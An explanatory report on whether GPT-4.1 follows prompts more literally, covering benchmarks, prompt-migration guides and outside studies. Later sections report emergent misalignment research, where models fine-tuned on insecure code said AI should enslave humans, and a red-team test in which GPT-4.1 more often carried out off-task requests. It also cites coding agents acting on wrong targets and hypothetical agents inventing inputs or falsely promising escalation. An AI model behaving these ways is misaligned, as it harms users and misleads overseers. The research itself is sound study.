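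### Could a literal and an inferring model get the same score?

To tell the gardening app's literal model from the inferring one, a test needs items in which the words of an instruction and its evident purpose call for different answers. The public tests contain few if any of these, partly because their designers took care to keep conflicts out:

- Zhou and colleagues filtered illogical combinations out of IFEval, such as a demand for five paragraphs in under 20 words.
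- He and colleagues removed conversations with conflicting instructions from Multi-IF, for example a request for a short summary followed by one for at least 800 words.
- In MultiChallenge's instruction retention category, users always state that their rule applies to the whole conversation, and they never contradict it later.

The designers had a good reason to leave out conflicting instructions, since a test item needs a right answer and people may disagree about how to resolve a conflict. But conflicting instructions require a model to infer what the writer meant. Someone who asks for a short summary and then for at least 800 words has probably changed their mind, and trying to satisfy both requests is a misreading.

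Small changes would turn the existing items into tests of literalness. The table below shows an instruction from each of four tests, with a hypothetical change to each.

| Test | Instruction | Hypothetical twist | Literal model | Inferring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Ask for the user's name, then their email address | The user begins with "Hi, I'm Ana" | Asks for her name anyway | Asks only for her email address |
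| MultiChallenge | Never recommend films rated 15 or 18 | The organiser wants a film for the adult volunteers' party | Keeps to the age limit | Suggests films for adults |
| IFEval | Answer entirely in lower case | The user needs a password that contains capitals | Gives a password that won't work | Keeps the capitals |
| Multi-IF | Write in capital letters | The next message asks for a condolence card | Writes the card in capitals | Goes back to normal type |

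Without the twist, both models give the same answer and get the same mark. The table omits COLLIE because its puzzles have no purpose beyond the count, so a model has nothing to infer. OpenAI has described its internal test only in outline. The hard prompts may include cases like Ana's, but none of the published examples is like hers.

IFEval also differs from a real product in that the same person sets the word limit and asks the question, in the same message, so the limit is clearly meant for that answer. In the gardening example, the developer wrote a rule months before anyone asked for ten vegetables. Most of the difficulty in reading a system prompt comes from this gap between the rule and the request, which IFEval doesn't test.

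MultiChallenge's allergy item tests whether a model infers that the user needs a dessert without nuts. But the model can pass without disobeying any instruction, because a nut-free dessert satisfies both the literal request and the user's intent.

GPT-4.5's results also suggest that these scores don't track literalness. According to the prompting guide, GPT-4.1 is more literal than its predecessors, which include GPT-4.5. If the tests measured literalness, GPT-4.5 should have scored lower than GPT-4.1, but it never did. The guide's claim might not hold for GPT-4.5, but it seems more likely that a model can do well on these tests whether or not it is literal.

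*Inverse IFEval* (September 2025) comes somewhat closer to the question. It covers instructions that go against habits a model picked up in training, and its review of earlier benchmarks found none with that focus. The gardening app example is different because the instruction conflicts with its writer's purpose rather than with the model's habits.

### Do IFEval gains carry over to new instructions?

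Because IFEval has only 25 kinds of instruction, a model can learn those kinds without getting better at following instructions in general. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested for this with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of instruction. One requires the answer to contain two statements for every question, and another requires a minimum number of different people's names. IFBench otherwise works like IFEval, with a program checking the answers.

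GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on IFBench, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of IFBench's instructions are harder than IFEval's, but Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had also overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular instructions too narrowly. They noted that some developers create training data from IFEval's own list of instruction types. OpenAI didn't say in its post whether GPT-4.1's training included anything similar. The IFBench result shows that GPT-4.1's 87.4% on IFEval is a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar instructions. GPT-4.1 might still lead GPT-4o on those instructions, since GPT-4o's score might drop just as far.

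Pyatkin and colleagues also showed how easy it is to raise an IFEval score. They trained Tülu 3, a small open model, by rewarding it whenever a program confirmed that it had followed a rule. Its IFEval score rose to 92.2%, above the figure OpenAI reported for GPT-4.1. They tracked its general answer quality with AlpacaEval 2 and trained another version with an added reward for good answers overall.

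| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for following checkable rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Also rewarded for general answer quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Some of the improvement carried over to IFBench, but general quality fell. Models trained this way tended to put the rule ahead of the task. If a user asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many models would write a usable recipe but break the rule, while the specially trained ones would tend to follow the rule at the recipe's expense. In an extreme case, a prompt combined a maths problem about a flower shop's prices with demands for certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The model printed the keywords in bold over and over instead of solving the problem.

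These results make it more plausible that GPT-4.1's literalness was a side effect of training for reliability, since rewarding compliance can make a model prioritize the wording of a rule over the purpose of the request. This is still a guess, because the experiments used small open models and OpenAI has not described its training in enough detail to compare. The last row of the table suggests that a developer can limit the side effect by accepting lower measured compliance.

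### Where the tests stand in 2026

When GPT-4.1 came out, o3-mini already scored 93.9% on IFEval and 98.7% on COLLIE, which left little room for improvement on either. Researchers still use IFEval, but often alongside a harder benchmark. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (August 2026), for example, reports results on both IFEval and IFBench and describes IFBench as more challenging.

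Multi-IF also remains in use, though papers don't always calculate its scores the same way. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives strict accuracy averaged over the three turns, for the Portuguese conversations only, while He and colleagues averaged strict and loose scores. In a July survey of such tests, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) still listed o1-preview's 2024 result as the best on Multi-IF, with a score that fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 70.7% on the third. It listed GPT-5, released in August 2025, as the leader on EvolIF, a newer test whose conversations get progressively harder, with 66.4%. Researchers continue to build harder tests of this kind, such as *ComplexIF* (2026), which appeared in November and combines several turns with several constraints.

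## What did users have to rewrite, and did it help?

Developers moving an old prompt to GPT-4.1 could use two OpenAI documents. The prompting guide gave general advice, and the Prompt Migration Guide gave a procedure for revising a prompt and a small test of that procedure. In the test, the original prompt did slightly better on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4, and revising it improved the result a little more. Some developers, however, saw old prompts fail, particularly prompts that had left the model to fill in gaps.

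### Writing down what earlier models guessed

In its prompting guide, OpenAI recommends starting with a section of general rules, then adding a section for any behaviour that needs more detail, and a numbered list if the model should follow a fixed order. Developers need to write the rules out because GPT-4.1 infers unstated ones less readily than earlier models did. If the answers are still wrong, OpenAI advises checking for mistaken, vague or conflicting instructions, and then adding examples. It also recommends that the rules include any important behaviour shown in the examples. A sample answer with no greeting, for instance, doesn't show whether the developer forbids greetings or just didn't need one there.

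The *Prompt Migration Guide* gives "Do not include irrelevant information" as an example of a vague instruction. OpenAI says GPT-4.1 may struggle to decide what is irrelevant, and so may drop essential details or include too much. The new version begins "Only include facts directly related to the main topic (X)" and then excludes personal anecdotes, unrelated history and side discussions. The developer replaces X with the actual topic.

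The rewrite helps in the cases it names. If the gardening app's developer filled in "growing vegetables", the model would have a clear reason to leave out the history of the tomato. But "directly related" is nearly as vague as "irrelevant", and it can exclude things the developer would want. Suppose a user asks how to prune tomato plants and mentions a puppy that chews everything. A literal model might leave out a warning that tomato leaves can make dogs ill, because the warning isn't directly related to growing vegetables, even though it's relevant to this user.

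### Conflicts, capitals and bribes

When two instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 usually follows the one that comes later in the prompt, according to OpenAI. Long prompts easily pick up conflicts because developers add a line whenever something goes wrong and rarely reread the rest. The gardening app's prompt might begin with its three-sentence limit and end with "Explain every step in full," added months later. A user who asks how to prune roses would then probably get a long answer, and swapping the two lines could shorten it.

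For prompts that include long documents, OpenAI found that instructions worked best when they appeared both before and after the documents. If they appeared only once, they worked better before the documents than after. OpenAI doesn't mention that repeating instructions can cause errors when a developer later edits only the first copy, because GPT-4.1 is more likely to follow the outdated copy nearer the end.

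OpenAI also advises developers to write prompts without all-caps, bribes or offers of tips at first. People had used these to get models to follow a rule, but GPT-4.1 might pay attention to such a rule "too strictly". If the gardening prompt says "NEVER recommend other shops", the model might refuse to tell a user where to buy a plant that the app's own shop doesn't stock. Any instruction that developers wrote to correct an old model's habits can cause a similar problem. In its guide to the current GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI tells developers to revisit lines such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already tends to write concisely.

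OpenAI doesn't follow the advice about capitals very closely in its own prompts. The long prompt behind its best GPT-4.1 coding score includes "MUST", "NEVER" and a whole sentence in capitals telling the model it can solve the problem without the internet. The guide allows capitals where a particular prompt needs them, but OpenAI doesn't report how this prompt performed without them.

The advice may not suit other companies' models either. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) adapted a prompt from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Putting key instructions in capitals raised the estimated share of correct answers by 2.6 points on the company's own questions and by 1.7 points on a public test. Both estimates are uncertain enough that capitals may have had no effect, but neither suggests that they made the answers worse.

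### "You must call a tool"

A tool is a function in the developer's software that the model can call, such as one that looks up a parcel by its order number. A developer who doesn't want the model to guess facts might write "you must call a tool before responding to the user." A customer might then ask "Where's my parcel?" without giving an order number.

The model can't both obey the rule and make a sensible tool call. OpenAI warns that it may invent an input or leave it empty. An empty order number will probably just produce an error, but an invented one could belong to someone else's parcel. OpenAI's remedy is to add an exception that tells the model to ask the user for any missing information.

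OpenAI says this failure is not unique to GPT-4.1, but it is a good example of how following an instruction literally can defeat its purpose. The developer wanted accurate answers, but the model obeyed the "must" by making an answer less accurate. A model that inferred the developer's intent would be more likely to ask for the order number without being told to. Developers can look for the same problem in their own prompts by checking each "always", "never" and "must" for situations where the model can't or shouldn't comply.

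The guide describes two other common failures. Models can repeat sample phrases word for word until they sound mechanical, so the guide recommends telling them to vary the wording. Some models also explain their decisions at length or add formatting that nobody requested, which is the opposite of literalness. OpenAI again recommends a more specific instruction for this.

### Three reminders for agents

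Some developers use GPT-4.1 as an agent, working through a task in many steps and using tools along the way. OpenAI recommends three reminders for any agent's system prompt. The persistence reminder tells the model to keep going until it has solved the user's problem. The tool-calling reminder tells it to look things up instead of guessing. The optional planning reminder tells it to write out a plan before each tool call and reflect on the result afterwards.

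OpenAI reports that these reminders raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified "by close to 20%". The benchmark uses hidden tests to check a model's fixes for real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. In its release post, it marked percentage-point gains with "abs", such as GPT-4.1's 21.4-point lead over GPT-4o on this benchmark, but the 20% figure has no such label.

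With its full prompt, GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems. If the reminders added 20 percentage points, it would have solved about 35% without them, barely more than the 33% that the release post implies for GPT-4o. If they instead raised the score by a fifth, it would have solved about 46% without them.

OpenAI also reports that prompting the model to plan raised the pass rate by 4%. Since planning is one of the three reminders, this gain is presumably part of the 20%. Describing tools in the API's dedicated field instead of in the prompt raised the pass rate by 2%. OpenAI doesn't say whether these figures are percentages or percentage points, or how many runs they are based on. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so the 2% gain is at most ten problems, and a nondeterministic model might gain or lose nearly that many by chance.

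The persistence reminder tells the model something that a person given the same job would take for granted. OpenAI includes one sample run in which the whole bug report is "Bug: Typerror..." GPT-4.1 replied that this was too vague to start debugging and listed the details it needed. Without waiting for them, it wrote a plan and asked to see the contents of the project folder to look for clues. A chatbot would more likely have stopped after asking for the details. OpenAI doesn't show what GPT-4.1 did with the same report without the reminders.

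Other developers took up the idea. In *4.1 Custom Mode*, a programmer who posts as burkeholland began a GPT-4.1 coding prompt with OpenAI's persistence reminder, copied word for word. The prompt then promised the model a bonus for speed, a kind of incentive OpenAI advised against. According to *Introducing Beast Mode 3.1*, a later version of the prompt forces GPT-4.1 to search the web before it acts.

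### The NewTelco prompt, read literally

OpenAI offers its sample prompt for NewTelco, a fictional phone company, as a demonstration of best practices. The prompt's tool rule has an exception: if the agent lacks the information for a look-up, it should ask the customer. But several other rules are ambiguous.

One rule is to always greet the user with "Hi, you've reached NewTelco, how can I help you?" In OpenAI's sample run, a customer travelling to France asks what international service will cost. GPT-4.1 follows the rule and begins with the full greeting, which is slightly awkward because the customer has already said what they need.

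It is less clear whether the agent should repeat the greeting when the customer asks a second question. Read literally, "always" calls for another greeting, and perhaps one in every message. The prompt ends with a sample exchange in which the agent greets the customer in its first message but not in the next one, after the look-up. This suggests that one greeting per question is enough, but the exchange ends before the customer asks a second question. OpenAI could have settled this by writing "Begin your first message of the conversation with" before the greeting.

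The table shows some other gaps.

| Rule in the prompt | Situation | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate to a human if the user asks | A customer asks for a person | How to do it, since the sample code defines only two tools and neither transfers a customer |
| Answer questions about the company only from retrieved information | The look-up finds nothing about France | Whether to admit this, search again or offer a human |
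| Cite a source for facts from "retrieved context" | A customer asks why their bill was so high | Whether account records need a citation, because another rule mentions only policy documents |
| Don't discuss criticism of any company | A customer complains about NewTelco | Whether to help or to change the subject |
| Repeat the customer's request back in each response | The agent reports what it found | Whether to repeat it again, which the sample exchange does not do |

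Most human agents would handle these situations without trouble, and GPT-4.1 might too, since a model can be more literal than earlier ones and still infer some things. But the escalation rule could fail in the same way as "you must call a tool". A model told to escalate but given no way to do so might tell the customer that a colleague is on the way. Adding one firm sentence, as OpenAI suggests, would probably fix any of these gaps once someone had noticed it.

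### OpenAI's test on 200 conversations

The *Prompt Migration Guide* is a notebook, a document with working code that developers can run on their own prompts. It has six steps:

1. The developer pastes in the old prompt.
2. GPT-4.1 lists the mandatory instructions it finds there, and the developer checks the list.
3. GPT-4.1 criticises the prompt, looking for ambiguity, undefined terms, conflicts and missing context.
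4. GPT-4.1 rewrites the prompt to fix these problems while changing as little as possible.
5. The developer tests the new prompt and repeats the earlier steps if necessary.
6. If the developer wants, another model (o3 in the notebook) adds best practices from the prompting guide.

In the third step, OpenAI tells GPT-4.1 to return an empty list if the prompt is already clear, but the code accepts only a list of one to six problems. A developer with a clear prompt would therefore get either an invented problem or an error message. The notebook recommends reading the criticisms before accepting them, and this conflict is one reason to do so.

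OpenAI tried the procedure on a prompt that asks a model to compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. The test used 200 rows from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that people had already judged. OpenAI measured how often the model chose the same answer as the human judges.

| Judge | Agreement with humans, turn one | Agreement with humans, turn two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, old prompt | 74% | 71% |
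| GPT-4.1, old prompt | 77% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, rewritten prompt | 80% | 72% |
| Another human | 81% | 76% |

The old prompt worked on GPT-4.1 without changes, agreeing with human judges slightly more often than it had on GPT-4. Rewriting it raised agreement by three percentage points on turn one and not at all on turn two. Across 200 conversations, three points is about six verdicts, or fewer if OpenAI left out ties, as it did when it compared the human judges with each other, so the gain could be due to chance. OpenAI also says that it tuned the new prompt for GPT-4.1, but not whether it did so on the test conversations, which would have inflated the result.

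The task was also fairly easy to migrate, because the old prompt already stated its criteria, warned against several kinds of bias and specified the form of the verdict. That left few gaps for GPT-4.1 to fill. A customer service prompt that people had been adding to for two years would have been a harder test.

An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 test questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model name. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 overall, but it did reliably better on 11.3% of the prompts and reliably worse on 8.3%. GPT-4.1 scored 72% on turn two with each prompt, but some of its verdicts could likewise have improved while as many got worse.

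Xu and Wu also found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict scoring. The two models scored almost exactly the same under loose scoring, which ignores errors like a stray opening line. People reading the answers might not notice these errors, but software that expects an exact format could fail.

### Migrations that broke

The most detailed account of a broken migration to GPT-4.1 comes from Tursio, whose search product turns plain-English questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, an early version of GPT-4, but only 98% of them on GPT-4.1. The failures were enough to hold up the company's automated release process.

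Several of the failures fit OpenAI's warning about literalness. When a user asked how something had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 didn't sort the results by date, because the question hadn't mentioned sorting. When a user asked it to "analyze delinquency", it tended to select only what the question named and didn't work out from the context what else the user would need. Tripathi and colleagues concluded that the model made inferences only when they explicitly told it to.

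So the developers told the model to infer what users left unstated. The old prompt for extracting filters, in simplified form, was a few short instructions followed by examples. The new one specifies the output format and what to return if there are no filters. It also includes the line "Infer implicit columns" and an instruction to use the most similar earlier question as a guide to filters that the user left unstated. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. In this case, a model that followed instructions literally could still infer intent, as long as the developer asked it to.

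The new prompt includes a flawed example, a request for records between January 2018 and August 2009. A person would probably have swapped the dates, but the model answer keeps them in that order, so the filter can't match anything.

Tripathi and colleagues added rules and examples together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. GPT-4.5 had all of GPT-4.1's problems and some others, and passed only 97.3% of the tests, so it is harder to blame the failures on something peculiar to GPT-4.1. Tripathi and colleagues also disclose that language models generated more than 30% of their paper.

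Some of Tursio's prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and the first migration took a couple of months. The company then built a set of 110 test questions, including hard ones that depend on unstated filters or sorting, and says this cut migration time to a couple of weeks.

The security company SplxAI had less success with revising an old prompt, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. It moved a financial adviser chatbot from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and found that its safeguards worked less well. Adding OpenAI's recommendations to the existing prompt didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse. Writing a prompt from scratch did help, but took four to five hours. This is some evidence against the Prompt Migration Guide's approach of keeping as much of the original wording as possible.

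Individual developers have also reported problems, though their accounts are harder to interpret. In *Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer wrote that an assistant had stopped using its tools after a switch from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. GPT-4 had used the tools even though the system prompt never mentioned them. In reply, someone suggested first checking that the tools were reaching the model, then describing in each one exactly when the model should use it. They also pointed out that GPT-4.1's input price was a fifteenth of GPT-4's, so the switch to a cheaper and possibly smaller model might explain the change as well as literalness does.

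A prompt can also seem to break when nobody has changed the model. In *GPT 4.1 Degradation over the past 30 days*, another developer complained that GPT-4.1 had begun to "forget" things with a long prompt that used to work perfectly. Putting the instructions at the end helped, but the developer said this lost the discount on repeated input and cost a lot more.

### How many developers rewrite their prompts?

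Some companies have moved to GPT-4.1 without asking customers to rewrite their prompts. Moveworks' *Model Update* (2026) told customers of its agent-building software in April that Moveworks had automatically switched them from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and they didn't need to do anything. Moveworks gave no test results. It may have checked the customers' prompts itself or assumed they would work.

That assumption can be reasonable. Casey and colleagues at the software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They rewrote its prompt by hand, following advice from the new model's maker, and also used two automatic tools to rewrite it. None of the new prompts was clearly better across both test sets. One automatic rewrite made answers to the public test worse, and they concluded that the original prompt "generalizes surprisingly well across models".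 For later models, OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends changing the model's name first and updating only the prompts tied to it.

Most developers seem to change the model's name in their code and little else. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected 5,139 public code changes that appeared to move software away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired or planned to retire. Only 8% of them modified a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned a set of tests in the accompanying message. These figures are rough, because 38% of the changes in a hand-checked sample were not real migrations, and some developers may have revised their prompts separately. Kim estimates that 82% of the real migrations away from models already shut down came after the shutdown date, when developers could no longer run the old model to compare its answers with the new model's.

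## Did outside tests find GPT-4.1 more literal and easier to control?

Independent testers found that GPT-4.1 can follow far more instructions at once than GPT-4o, but this doesn't show whether it reads them more literally. Testing that requires prompts where the wording and the evident intent call for different outputs.

### The literal rate and the compliance rate

The literal rate is the share of such prompts on which a model follows the wording. The compliance rate is the share of clear prompts, where wording and intent agree, on which it does what is asked. The table uses invented figures for two imaginary models.

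| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed clear prompts (out of 200) | 180 | 180 |
| **Compliance rate** | **90%** | **90%** |
| Followed the wording when intent differed (out of 100) | 70 | 20 |
| Followed the intent instead | 20 | 70 |
| Did neither, or asked a question | 10 | 10 |
| **Literal rate** | **70%** | **20%** |

These models would get the same score on a benchmark like IFEval, but a prompt that worked well on Model B could fail often on Model A.

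The test prompts should cover two situations. In one, an instruction's wording covers a case that its writer would have exempted, as when the gardening app has a three-sentence limit and a user asks for ten vegetables. In the other, the wording leaves out a case that the writer would have wanted included. For example, if the app's prompt says to warn users that foxgloves are poisonous, a literal model might recommend lily of the valley, which is also poisonous, without a warning. Testers should report the two results separately because a model could be literal about limits but not about omissions.

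They should also keep only prompts that nearly everyone reads the same way, since even InstructGPT's trained contractors sometimes disagreed.

OpenAI in effect claims that GPT-4.1 has a higher literal rate than its predecessors. No published test seems to compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o on this measure, though several studies come close.

### Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa

The closest outside test is *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), in which models followed building instructions that sometimes left out details. The instructions came from two speakers. Pragmatic Pia left out details that the context made clear, but when Literal Lisa left something out, filling it in from context was often a mistake. The table shows how often each model chose the contextual reading of an incomplete instruction. The figures for Lisa cover cases where earlier feedback suggested that this reading was probably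 wrong.

| Model | With Pia | With Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 98% | 79% |
| Claude | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini | 88.8% | 70% |

The remaining responses may include plain errors, so the literal rate with Pia was at most 2% for GPT and about 11% for Gemini. GPT and Gemini moved away from the contextual reading after feedback, but Claude did not. The literal rate can depend on who a model is working with as well as on the model. The study included only one GPT model, so it can't show a change from one generation to the next.

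A model may also detect what someone wants and still not act on it. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a classifier using a model's internal activity identified the intent of all 23 messages in a small hand-written set. In a separate test with 60 cases, the model acted on the user's intent only 65% of the time. Stating the intent in the system prompt raised this to 93%, but a vague request to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%. This gives developers a reason to spell out the inference they want, as Tursio did when it told GPT-4.1 to infer implicit columns. The results also suggest that a company could make a model act more literally without making it worse at understanding people.

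Some literal answers are misunderstandings. *PILAPS* (2026) tested whether models grasp implied meaning in English and Chinese. Literal readings were the largest group of errors in 31 of 32 combinations of model and language. In longer dialogues, they made up 54% of the models' errors on English irony and 76% on Chinese irony, and they were a larger share of models' errors than of people's in every category. These are shares of wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a model is literal overall. But a test of literalness would need to distinguish a model that understands the implied meaning and still follows the wording from one that misses the implied meaning.

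*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes a different standard, under which a model that understands intent should respond equally well to two prompts that express the same intent in different words. A model that becomes more literal, as its maker advertises, can score lower by that standard as a result.

Guessing can also cause harm, especially when a model can take actions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes 69 families of tasks in running software systems, based on real incidents, with instructions of varying clarity. The researchers tested five set-ups of widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous, and hints about how much damage an action could do had little effect. The researchers counted requests for clarification separately from refusals and from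 actions that went too far. Because asking Ana which server she means is neither literal nor a guess, a test of the literal rate should also count requests for clarification separately.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how models handle requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, might need to mention visas or warn about the weather. Each prompt stated only ten of its task's requirements. Programs and language models then checked the answers against all 20, and the language models' verdicts matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

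On average, the three models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) met 41.1% of the unstated requirements with at least 98% accuracy. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations. A visa reminder, for example, matters only for a trip abroad, so a developer who tests the prompt only on domestic trips won't notice that it is missing.

The remaining 58.9% does not measure how often a model took prompts literally. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if even one of three people considered it important, so many of the unstated requirements were far from obvious. Meeting a requirement also doesn't prove that a model inferred it, since a model that always opens with a summary will satisfy a developer who wanted one.

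The study does help explain why migrations fail. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a new version replaced an old one, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements the prompt left unstated, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

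If GPT-4.1 is more literal than GPT-4o, it should meet fewer unstated requirements while following the stated ones at least as well. Yang and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1, but they found that even an update within the GPT-4o line could make the model stop meeting some unstated requirements. A prompt that fails on GPT-4.1 may likewise have depended on some GPT-4o behavior that OpenAI happened to change, so stories about broken prompts are limited evidence that GPT-4.1 is more literal.

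Writing every requirement into the prompt only partly helps. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 85.0% when a prompt contained 19 requirements. Some of the requirements conflicted, but accuracy also fell for others with no obvious conflict. With Llama 3.3, Yang and colleagues used an automatic method to choose which requirements to leave out, which raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%.

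### How many instructions can GPT-4.1 follow at once?

A literal model needs longer prompts, so it matters how well it follows them. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4.1, on a benchmark called IFScale. Each model had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, such as "accountability". A program counted how many appeared in exactly the form requested. The table gives the percentage that did, averaged over five runs.

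| Words requested | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| 50 | 98.8 | 82.8 | 93.6 |
| 100 | 95.4 | 49.0 | 90.8 |
| 250 | 74.0 | 22.2 | 65.0 |
| 500 | 48.9 | 15.4 | 43.0 |

These results are the strongest outside support for OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 made major gains over GPT-4o. On 100-word lists, GPT-4.1 missed about 5 words and GPT-4o missed 51. GPT-4.1 also beat GPT-4.5 on all but the shortest lists, unlike in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-4.1 mini did better than GPT-4o at all five list lengths in the table.

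But IFScale measures compliance, because "include the exact word" leaves nothing to infer. Its closest evidence on literalness comes from the types of errors models made. Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguished leaving a word out from changing its form, such as writing "accountable" instead of "accountability". Their ratios imply that, on lists of 100 words, GPT-4o changed the form of about ten and GPT-4.1 changed one or two. GPT-4.1 followed the wording more closely, but the user also wanted that exact wording.

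The order of instructions also mattered. When the list had 250 words, GPT-4.1's error rate was 1.67 times as high in the last third as in the first third. Moving a rule to the end of a very long prompt therefore makes GPT-4.1 more likely to fail to follow it. This is consistent with OpenAI's advice that GPT-4.1 usually follows the later of two conflicting instructions, because the words on these lists don't conflict.

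A keyword list is also more uniform than a real system prompt. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined how coding agents follow the standing instructions that programmers write for a project. Compliance clustered strongly at two levels instead of around the average. An agent with 90% average compliance could always obey nine rules and never obey the tenth, even if the tenth matters most to the developer.

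GPT-4.1 performed about as well in a repeat of the IFScale test, but its results no longer stand out. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, describes a 2026 rerun in which GPT-4.1's results followed much the same curve as before. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on most lists of up to 5,000, though at very long lengths it sometimes stopped and said that the report was impractical. Arize suggests that developers can now write very detailed prompts, but cautions that including named words does not prove that a model follows every kind of instruction.

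### Models fine-tuned on insecure code

In April 2025, two outside findings suggested that GPT-4.1 might be less aligned than GPT-4o. A model is aligned to the extent that its behaviour fits human values and the intentions of the people responsible for it.

The AI researcher Owain Evans and his colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on examples in which a user asked for simple code and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The group calls this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk that month, Evans said that GPT-4.1 had "substantially higher probabilities of misaligned responses" than GPT-4o after the same kind of training.

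*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature in January 2026, reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in roughly 20% of cases, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in about 50%. The researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned.

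Press coverage made the finding sound broader than it was. For example, AiNews' headline, *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, left out the fine-tuning, which the article did mention. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) used the same eight questions, with higher scores meaning better alignment, and included the models as OpenAI sold them.

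| Version | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| As sold by OpenAI | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 93.6 | 95.7 |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 41.9 | 67.7 |

On these questions, the two models were equally well aligned until they were trained on insecure code. The effect of that training still matters to developers who fine-tune models, particularly because they may not notice the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after such training, GPT-4.1, like GPT-4o, gave more misaligned answers in coding contexts, so ordinary test questions can miss much of the problem.

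Literalness is an unlikely explanation for the gap. In the Nature paper's supplement, Evans's group linked the gap to size and capability, because the effect was also stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1 mini and almost absent in GPT-4o mini. The group favoured the explanation that a model infers a malicious intention behind the training examples and carries it into other situations. Training on the same kind of code caused almost no misalignment when the users in the examples asked for insecure code and gave a reason. If the group's explanation is right, GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at picking up a purpose that nobody had written down, which is close to the opposite of being literal. But learning from thousands of examples is very different from reading a prompt, so the result is weak evidence either way about how often GPT-4.1 takes prompts literally.

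Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found that, in four other model families, models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment. Its researchers acknowledge that this may only reflect how sensitive each model is to fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o started out equally aligned in Costa and Vicente's test, so starting alignment can't explain why GPT-4.1 fell further.

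### SplxAI and the list of everything else

The other finding concerned GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) describes how the finance chatbot's safeguards weakened after its move from GPT-4o. The company ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks to try to make the chatbot misbehave, in 11 categories that included leaking confidential data and recommending competitors. The clearest difference was in requests outside the chatbot's job. GPT-4o carried out about 9% of them and GPT-4.1 nearly 30%. SplxAI's examples were fairly harmless, such as trivia questions and unit conversions.

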